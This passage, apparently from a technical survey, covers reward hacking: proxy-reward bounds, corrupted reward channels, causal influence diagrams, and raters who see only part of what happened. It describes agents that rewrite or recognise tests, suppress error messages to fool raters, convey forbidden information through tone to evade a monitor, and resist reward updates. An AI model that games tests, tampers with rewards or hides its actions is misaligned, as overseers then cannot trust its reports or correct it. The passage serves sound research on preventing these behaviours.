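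If the correlation $r$ is 0.8, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6. When $\chi^2$ is 0.25 and the proxy return has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the bound is $(0.4-0.3)/0.8$, so the true return must have risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. When $\chi^2$ is 4 and the proxy return has risen by 1 standard deviation, the bound is $(1-1.2)/0.8$, so the true return may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations, even though the proxy gained more than in the first case.

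A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$. The proxy return can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the guaranteed improvement is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This limit is half of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when $r$ is 0.8 and about a twentieth of it when $r$ is 0.1.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Write $g$ for the rise in the proxy return in standard deviations. The true return then changes by at least

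$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

standard deviations. In the two cases above this gives 0.14 and −0.24, so the simpler bound loses little.

A high correlation gives much weaker protection than it seems to. Suppose the reference policy recognises the tests in one attempt in a thousand, and otherwise writes honest code that works 60% of the time. The test result and the true reward disagree only on that one attempt, so their correlation is 0.998. If training then produces an agent that always recognises the tests, $\chi^2$ is 999, and the bound allows the true return to fall by 1.22 standard deviations. The true return does fall by that much, from 0.6 to zero, so the bound is correct but allows a total loss in this example.

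### Why chi-squared, and why visit counts

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing both parts of the usual KL penalty on action probabilities.

Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio between the two policies' visit counts, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. If an agent always recognises the tests, and the reference policy recognises them once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, the KL divergence rises from 6.9 to 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence rises from 999 to about a million. The bound uses the square root of chi-squared, so its penalty is about 32 times larger for the rarer behaviour, while KL only doubles. The steeper penalty makes sense because the correlation carries the least information about rare behaviour.

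The argument for visit counts is that small changes in action probabilities can add up over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's action probabilities, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. In their construction, the agent starts in a good state and can slip into a bad one that it never leaves, and the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. The proxy and true rewards agree on two other states, which keeps their overall correlation positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy slips with 1% probability at each step. Raising that probability to 2% barely changes the policy's actions, with a KL divergence of about 0.004 in the good state, but cuts its discounted time there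 by a third. For any penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared at any strength, they can choose a discount factor at which the penalised proxy improves while the true return falls below the reference policy's.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visit counts. With KL, the two penalties are still equivalent when the modeller treats each token as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They can differ for a coding agent that runs commands, because the agent can reach the same set of files in many ways and the tools may respond unpredictably.

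### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. An agent trained on speed alone parks a car on the on-ramp permanently, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars stuck behind the parked one wait. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a diabetes environment, the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

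In the language-model environment, the model being fine-tuned has 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five runs for each method at its best penalty strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over visit counts |
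|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training on the proxy alone performed worse than the reference policy in every environment. Basing the penalty on how often the agent visits each state made a large difference in the diabetes and tomato environments. The usual KL penalty barely matched the reference policy or fell short of it in the pandemic and diabetes simulators. The choice of divergence had a less consistent effect, and the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state visit frequencies.

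For the language model, the main advantage of chi-squared was reliability. With chi-squared, the trained model beat the reference policy at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, compared with two of nine for KL. When another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the trained models' answers with the reference policy's, the median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, but one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter judge is also only a proxy for the true reward, and the researchers didn't train on it directly because they found that a model could game it too.

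More seriously, Liu and colleagues point out that the best penalty strength was chosen by looking at the true reward, which nobody can do in a real application. When they reran the visit-count method on the pandemic simulator, it scored −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01, which is gaming by the method's own definition.

They attribute part of the problem to how the original method estimates the ratio of visit counts. It trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and that network had received too few updates to detect when the agent went somewhere new. With more updates, the original method scored −11.06. Their own method, which trains against the worst reward consistent with an assumed correlation, scored −11.01. In traffic, however, the original method had the higher true return.

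### Low training error and a bad policy

Developers can check a learned reward model's error on data, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that low error implies high correlation with the true reward. If the mean squared error on the reference policy's visits is at most $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This check may make a learned model seem safer than a hand-written test, but the agent with the 0.998 correlation suggests that even a high correlation can offer little protection.

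In the general construction, a behaviour such as recognising the tests makes up a fraction $p$ of the training data. The reward model gives this behaviour 1 when its true value is 0 and is exactly right about everything else, so its average error is $p$. If no honest policy succeeds every time, the policy that maximises the reward model always recognises the tests, and its true return is zero. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no error rate above zero is low enough to rule this out by itself.

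*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the matching bound. If the average absolute error on the data is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\ge J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\varepsilon\,C(\pi),$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy produces an answer and how often the data contain it. The proof that nothing better is possible uses the same idea as the construction, and concentrates all the error on the answers with the highest ratio. With $p=0.001$, the error is 0.001 and the ratio is 1,000, so the bound allows a gap of 1 between proxy and true return, which is the gap that occurs.

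Low proxy error guarantees a good result if every possible answer is common enough in the data. If each answer makes up at least a fraction $m$ of the data and the proxy's average absolute error is $\varepsilon$, the chosen answer's true reward is at most $\varepsilon/m$ below the best possible. This bound can be useful for an agent with ten possible actions. But a coding agent could write so many different programs that $m$ is practically zero, which makes the bound too loose to help.

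Collecting more data helps only up to a point. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every method of learning from the data, some true reward forces a regret of the order of

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{N}}.$$

In this formula, $C$ limits how far the policy may move from the data, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from, and $N$ is the number of examples. $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains when none of those functions is exactly right. More examples shrink the second term but not the first.

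These are worst cases, and they don't show that real reward models make errors of this kind.

### Which inputs a practitioner can estimate

Each bound combines quantities that a company can measure during training with at least one that depends on the true reward.

| Bound | Measurable without the true reward | Needs the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | Proxy gain per step; change in visit counts | Largest possible angle $\theta$ |
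| Correlation | Proxy gain and its standard deviation; $\chi^2$ | Correlation $r$; $\sigma_R$, to convert the result into units of true reward |
| Training error | Ratio of policy to data, $C$ | Error $\varepsilon$ |

Even the quantities in the measurable column take some work to measure. A company can directly compute the probability a language model assigns to a given answer, but for an agent that uses tools, it has to estimate visit counts from many rollouts.

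For the other column, the company needs to establish the true reward for a sample of behaviour, for instance by having experts review the code. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the correlation on that sample and using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 reviewed attempts and a measured correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86.

The assumed value of $r$ can matter a great deal. When the traffic agent was trained on the assumption that $r$ was 0.3, its true return was −750, better than the reference policy's −1,004. Assuming 0.9 gave −1,337, which was worse than the reference policy.

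Sampling from the reference policy can miss rare behaviour, and no confidence interval corrects for this. If the policy detects the tests once in a thousand attempts, there is a 90% chance that 100 reviewed attempts contain no such case, and a 37% chance that 1,000 contain none. When the sample contains none, the unit tests and the experts agree every time, so the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

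A better plan is to review the kind of behaviour that training is likely to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) analyses this approach for developers who can choose which outputs to have judged. It bounds the regret by how accurate the corrected reward is on those outputs and how well those outputs cover a range of policies between the one that the proxy would produce and the one that the true reward would produce. Nobody can compute that range directly because the true reward is unknown. The paper instead assumes a class of possible true rewards and covers the worst case within it, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the class is chosen.

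## Mapping which parts of the feedback loop an agent can influence

A company that knows little about its proxy's errors usually still knows its own training setup well, including which files the agent can write to, which program reads them and what a reviewer sees. Before training starts, researchers can use these details to build a model and find places where the reward could go wrong.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, take an ordinary Markov decision process and add a corruption function. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes

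$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

Where the reward is measured correctly, $C_s$ leaves it unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1. For the coding agent, $C_s$ leaves the reward for an honest submission unchanged, but if the code recognises the tests, it turns the true reward of 0 into 1.

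### Why the agent needs an assumption about the corruption

Suppose an agent must learn what is valuable from observed rewards alone, and those rewards could be corrupted in any way. Honest solutions and code that recognises the tests both earn an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, honest solutions are truly worth 1 and test-recognising code is worth 0, so the tests wrongly reward test recognition. In another, the true values are swapped, and the tests wrongly reward honest solutions. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If it solves 70% of tasks and recognises the tests in the rest, it loses 0.3 in the first world and 0.7 in the second. It minimises its worst-case loss by splitting its attempts evenly, which loses 0.5 in each world.

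The general proof works the same way. For every true reward function $\dot R$ with values between 0 and 1, some corruption function makes $\dot R$ and $1-\dot R$ indistinguishable to the agent. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. The developers know that solutions are the valuable submissions, but the agent can't learn this from test results.

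Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent large losses of reward. Everitt and colleagues consider an easy environment in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. If 100 states might be corrupt and at most two are, a standard agent can still lose 99% of the achievable reward. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it eventually settles on the state that looks best, and its observations would not reveal that this state is corrupt.

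The agent does better if it picks at random among the states with high observed reward instead of always choosing the highest, a method called quantilisation. If at most 0.1% of states in such an environment are corrupt, an agent that picks among states with an observed reward above about 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1, loses at most 0.06 per step on average. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) instead assume that the corruption is "spiky", which roughly means that corrupt rewards stand out sharply from those of nearby states. Their algorithm can then detect the corrupt states and learn the best policy, which it did in two small grid worlds.

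### Feedback from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Of the four possible pairs of true rewards, it can rule out only 1 and 0, because both observations would then be wrong. Suppose instead that the agent can observe the rewards of both states from each state, and sees 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 both times. Those must be the true rewards, since otherwise both states would be corrupt.

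More generally, the agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that is certainly safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number that can be corrupt. In the second case, most of the observations are correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Watching a person act often doesn't meet this condition, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of states that person can soon reach. Everitt and colleagues have more confidence in stories, which can describe any state, and in careful evaluations that a supervisor makes while the agent is in the lab.

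A supervisor could rerun the coding agent's submission on a clean machine that the agent has never touched. This would expose a falsified test report but not code that recognises the tests, because the flawed tests would give the same wrong result on any machine. To catch such code, the supervisor would have to write new tests or read the submission.

### Drawing the loop as a causal influence diagram

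A corruption function describes where the reward is wrong, but not how the agent could make it wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to show this. In these diagrams, square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent quantities the agent tries to maximise, and round chance nodes represent everything else that can vary.

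An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node at its tail may affect the node at its head. An arrow into a decision node, drawn as a dotted line, means that the agent knows the value at its tail when it decides. Arrows can't form a loop, so a file that the agent may change needs one node for its original version and another for its final version.

Suppose the coding agent runs a single script that can write to both the solution file and the test file, and a grader then runs the tests. The diagram of this setup has eight nodes.

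| Node | Kind | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Chance | None |
| Original test file | Chance | Task description |
| Script | Decision | Task description, original test file |
| Solution file | Chance | Script |
| Final test file | Chance | Original test file, script |
| Test result | Chance | Solution file, final test file |
| Reward | Utility | Test result |
| Whether the code works on every input | Chance | Task description, solution file |

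The diagram has an arrow from the script to the final test file because the agent has permission to write to that file. The specification failure appears as a missing arrow from the last node to the reward.

### Testing for an incentive to control a node

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a node exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that node, to a utility node. The final test file is on such a path (script → final test file → test result → reward), and so is the solution file. The original test file is not, because it precedes the agent's decision. The node for whether the code works on every input is not on such a path either, so the agent gains nothing from making the code work beyond what the tests check.

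The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let $U$ be the reward under an optimal policy, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if the node $X$ alone took the value it would have had under some other action $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb E[U_{X_d}\mid \text{what the agent knows}]\neq \mathbb E[U\mid \text{what the agent knows}].$$

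Suppose the agent's script replaces the tests with ones that accept anything, then submits an empty function and earns a reward of 1. With the original test file and everything else the same, the empty function would have earned 0, so the agent's control over the test file affects its reward.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. No choice of probabilities and rewards can produce an incentive without a path. When there is a path, some choices do produce one, but the actual setup may not be among them.

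The engineer can remove the incentive to edit the tests by breaking the path, either making the test file read-only or restoring the original before scoring. The path through the solution file has to stay, because an honest solution also earns its reward through it. Code that recognises the tests reaches the reward by the same path, so the test for control can't distinguish it from an honest solution.

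The dotted arrows are more useful here. An agent that can read the original tests can write code that depends on them, and hiding the test file removes the arrow from the tests to the code. But if the same task comes up many times in training with the same tests, the agent may still find the stored answers by trial and error. A diagram of a single attempt doesn't show this route.

### Judging future plans by the current reward function

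Protecting files works only as long as the agent can't get around the protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for objectives that give even a very capable agent no reason to tamper.

Write $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at step $t$, for instance the contents of the test file. At step $k$, a standard agent maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, and it can raise this sum by making later versions of the function more generous. The alternative is to maximise

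$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

which judges every future state by the reward function in force now. The agent's next action comes too late to change $\Theta_k$.

The standard agent expects a reward of 1 from overwriting the tests and submitting an empty function. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function expects 0, because an empty function fails the current tests. Both agents expect 0.6 from an honest attempt that works 60% of the time, and 1 from code that recognises the current tests. Using the current reward function therefore removes this reason to tamper with the tests, but not the reason to game them.

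One path through the later reward function remains, because that function will guide the agent's later actions, and those actions affect states that the agent judges by its current function. If a developer is about to add stricter tests, an agent that takes this into account may try to block the update. To remove this path, the agent has to plan as if it would keep following its current function, even though it will follow the new one.

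Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do in a grid world where the task is to collect diamonds. The initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but visiting the user corrects it, and special tiles let the agent alter it. The standard agent changes the function to reward both objects and collects both. Another agent judges by the current function but anticipates changes to it, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The third ignores future changes, so it neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and it collects diamonds as intended.

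This last result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state and the function used to evaluate it. Each assumption corresponds to a missing arrow. If the company also ships its test file to customers, for example, editing the file changes the world directly, so the agent may have a reason to edit it.

An agent that falsifies the report a grader reads changes the reward function's input, not the function itself, so this problem needs a different remedy. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the underlying state. A false report wouldn't change those beliefs if the agent knew the report was false, but the reward function would have to interpret the beliefs correctly.

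### Raters who see only part of what happened

When people judge an agent's work, the reward depends on what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) assumes that a rater sees a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the log with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training assumes the rater saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same log, it learns how good each sequence of events looks to the rater.

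Let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be a policy's average apparent return and $J(\pi)$ its true return. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate what happened, counting underestimates as zero, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it looks better to raters (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$) and they overestimate it more (higher $E^+$). It shows overjustification if it has less true value (lower $J$) and raters underestimate it less (lower $E^-$).

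Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur when training picks a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Switching from the truly best policy to the trained one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. Because this difference equals $E^+ - E^-$, either $E^+$ has risen (deceptive inflation), $E^-$ has fallen (overjustification), or both.

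In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package. It can suppress error messages, so that a failed second installation leaves no trace in the log. Compared with stopping after the driver, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6. If the log has no trace of the second package, the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. A rater who considers these equally likely values the log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favours suppressing errors. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3. If half of the installations fail, the average overestimate is 1.5.

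Hiding no longer benefits the agent once the rater's suspicion exceeds five in six. At 90% suspicion, the rater scores the silent log at −5.4. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the driver. Stopping produces the same silent log and gets the same −5.4. The trained agent therefore attempts the installation with full logging, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than a silent log.

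In all these cases, a causal influence diagram has a path through the log. The model of the rater's beliefs provides the numbers to calculate when hiding a failure benefits the agent.

If developers knew the rater's beliefs, they could correct for them when inferring the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where standard training chose a bad policy, and it produced the truly best policy in three of them. In the fourth, with 50% suspicion, the agent still suppressed errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without suppression, so the rater's comparisons can determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. Many reward functions fit that average, including some that assign a higher value to suppression.

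Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's belief by how strongly the rater thinks certain features are present, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. This avoids having to write down the rater's probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody can do for a real rater. They prove that feedback determines the true return if the rater's beliefs about the available observations together cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to approximate the rater's features, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

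### Diagrams of language-model training

Much recent causal work on language models concerns errors in the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) use causal graphs to train reward models that depend less on irrelevant features, such as an answer's length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a path from the response through features like bullet points to the reward model's estimate, but no arrow from those features to what the person prefers. These graphs have no decision nodes, so they don't show what an agent could gain over several steps. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses causal influence diagrams, but the agents draw them during a task to help them choose safer actions.

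In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the diagrams to training itself. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a programming task, then writes code that has to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness but not coverage. Under ordinary training, a path runs from the test-writing step through the tests to the later reward for passing them, so the agent can gain by writing easy tests.

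MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The diagram for each step therefore has no path to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by making the current step look good to the overseer.

The results matched the diagram. With ordinary training, the agent wrote tests that were correct but trivial, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA used the same feedback and produced a lower measured reward but better code. The researchers ran each method ten times in a deliberately artificial setup, where the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

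MONA doesn't remove the incentive to hardcode the expected outputs, since hardcoding takes only one step. It can also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee.

### Missing arrows and agents that are not optimal

Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows how easily a diagram can omit an arrow. The agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision. In one version, they replaced the overseer's opinion with a score of the decision that a frozen model made from the rewritten text. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen model responded to that tone. The approval now depended on an outcome that the agent could influence,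 which restored a path that MONA was supposed to remove.

File permissions can leave similar gaps. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a coding environment with tests that no honest solution can pass, where the test files are read-only and the system reverts any edits before scoring. One agent created a new file that an impossible test expected to find, arguing that it was a "test fixture" and not a test file. A diagram with a single node for the test file would omit this route. An engineer is more likely to catch it by starting from the reward, listing everything the grader reads, and checking whether the agent can write to any of it.

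Even a complete diagram shows only what an optimal agent would gain. Everitt and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* that it doesn't show the relative strength of incentives. Training may never discover a path to that gain, and researchers dispute whether trained agents pursue reward at all. Conversely, a behaviour can persist even when the reward discourages it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality indirectly without mentioning it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it before training.

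## Modelling goals that the reward leaves out

A causal influence diagram can show that no path runs from the readability of the agent's code to its reward, but not how much readability the company will lose. To work that out, a modeller has to specify what the agent gains by neglecting readability. The usual answer, taken from economics, is that effort put into one quality isn't available for another.

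*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Standard models gave the agent a single task, so they could represent only the supporters' side.

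In their model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. These efforts are worth $B(t_1,t_2)$ to the school and cost the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$. The school can measure only basic skills, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha$ per unit of measured result. If the measure is free of noise and the teacher does some of both tasks, the best rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

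$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The fraction is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If the tasks don't interact, the fraction is zero and the school should pay the full value of basic skills. If the two skills are equally valuable and each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the school should pay half that value. If each extra unit displaces a whole unit, the school should pay nothing for test results, even though it can measure them perfectly.

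"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a building contractor whose job is worthless without some care that nobody can measure. The contractor will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that effort is divided. Any bonus for measured results would move all of it to the measured part and leave the job worthless, so a fixed wage is best.

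*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that can't specify everything its author wants. The comparison has limits. A school can pay teachers a fixed wage instead of performance pay because they teach some thinking skills anyway. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is to skip training on the tests and rely on the habits it already has. A language model also has no obvious personal cost of effort, so formal models of AI mostly replace that cost with a fixed budget.

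### What happens to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by $L$ attributes, each with a minimum value. True value $U$ rises with every attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises strictly with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always makes room to raise another. The proxy covers fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it covers. The model's only assumptions about the agent's path are that the agent changes the state gradually and eventually brings the proxy as high as it can go.

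The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly in order to raise a rewarded attribute, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

Suppose the true value of the agent's code is the square root of its correctness plus the square root of its readability. Correctness and readability can add up to at most 10, and training rewards only correctness.

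| Stage | Correctness | Readability | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Unused budget goes to correctness | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Readability's share goes there too | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

The first six units of correctness do not reduce readability. Just past that point, more correctness adds value at a rate of 0.18 per unit, but the readability it displaces was worth 0.35 per unit. The true value therefore falls from there on while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers have also measured this pattern in real training runs.

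The company still ends up better off than when it started. If the agent had started at (4, 4), which is worth 4, the same final state would have been a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may do no harm, and their second theorem identifies when it must do harm.

### When the loss has no limit

If true value is $\ln(\text{correctness})+\ln(\text{readability})$, it starts at 1.39 and rises to 2.77 when correctness is 8 and readability is 2. It falls to about −0.01 at (9.9, 0.1) and −2.30 at (9.99, 0.01). Each further tenfold cut in readability lowers the value by another 2.3, while the remaining gain in correctness adds about 0.001. The value therefore has no lower limit as readability approaches zero. With square roots instead of logarithms, losing the last two units of readability lowers the value by at most 1.41.

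The second theorem covers the general case. Suppose that, for every level of value $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set, which here means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either infeasible or worth less than $u$. Then, for any $u$, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the true value to $u$ or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised by a route that avoids this. The logarithmic example satisfies the condition once each quality is measured by its logarithm, which can fall without limit as the quality approaches zero.

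The sum of the logarithms of correctness and readability is unbounded below, but their product never falls below zero. Both functions rank all programs identically, so the company can't learn which one is right by comparing finished programs. The difference matters when the company faces risk, because with the logarithmic function it would refuse any gamble with even the slightest chance of zero readability. Few companies feel that way about readability, though some might about security. The product implies only that unreadable code is worthless, and Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same assumption about work done without the contractor's unmeasured care.

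### The proposed remedies

One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the omitted attributes. If readability must stay at 2, the agent stops at (8, 2), and every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this constraint is hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the company reviews all the attributes and rewards those with the highest sensitivity, meaning the value gained per unit of budget used. At (8, 2) that is readability, so the company rewards readability for a while, and the agent moves back towards (5, 5). This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and moves only a little between reviews. If the agent can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of readability for a tiny gain in correctness, and the only safe choice is to switch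 it off at once.

With many attributes, changing the proxy alone can stall before reaching the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies reaches it if $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex. In the combined method, the company rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent holds the rest fixed.

For a coding agent, periodically reviewing the reward looks more realistic than freezing unknown attributes. The company doesn't have to score readability on every rollout, but experts must assess it now and then, and the agent must not interfere when the company changes the reward.

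### Gaming as an equilibrium

The agent in that model has no regard for omitted attributes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for one that has absorbed some of its designers' aims. It divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ qualities, each with diminishing returns. The company gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards only $K$ of the qualities, with weights $r_i$. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising a sum with the weights

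$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. In the square-root example, let $\lambda=0.5$ and set the company's weights and the reward for correctness all to 1. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5, and it splits the budget in proportion to their squares, which gives (8, 2). With $\lambda=0.9$, the split is about (9.9, 0.1).

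Wang and Huang prove that an omitted quality never gets more effort than it would in the company's ideal split. The ratio of the agent's weight to the company's is lowest for omitted qualities, at $1-\lambda$. If one of them got more effort than in the ideal split, every other quality would have to as well, which would exceed the budget. Their "equilibrium" is only the agent's best response to a fixed evaluation. They also state that the company always loses some value, but this requires a condition, such as every quality getting some effort. If the company wants all the effort to go into one rewarded quality, the agent does that and no value is lost.

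According to the abstract, all this follows from five axioms that Wang and Huang consider undeniable. The axiom about behaviour is only that the agent responds positively to evaluation. The proof also requires the agent's effort to fit the formula above, a much stronger condition that the paper introduces separately as the "Behavioral Regularity Assumption". A trained model might have a different $\lambda$ for each quality, or one that changes during training. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, but leave the experiments to future work. Their claim that the result holds for every alignment method therefore depends on an untested assumption.

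The argument also assumes that the score leaves out readability, because finite evaluation alone would not cause the harm. If a grader combined correctness and readability into the single number $\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{r}$, the feedback would still have only one dimension, but the agent would have no reason to neglect either quality.

The paper proposes a "distortion index", the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$, to predict which qualities an agent will overdo. According to the paper, a rewarded quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. The running example contradicts this. If the reward for correctness is 0.8, its index is 0.9, but the agent puts 7.6 units of effort into correctness instead of the ideal 5, because readability's index is only 0.5. The true threshold depends on the other qualities. Still, the quality with the lowest index never gets too much effort, and the one with the highest never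 gets too little.

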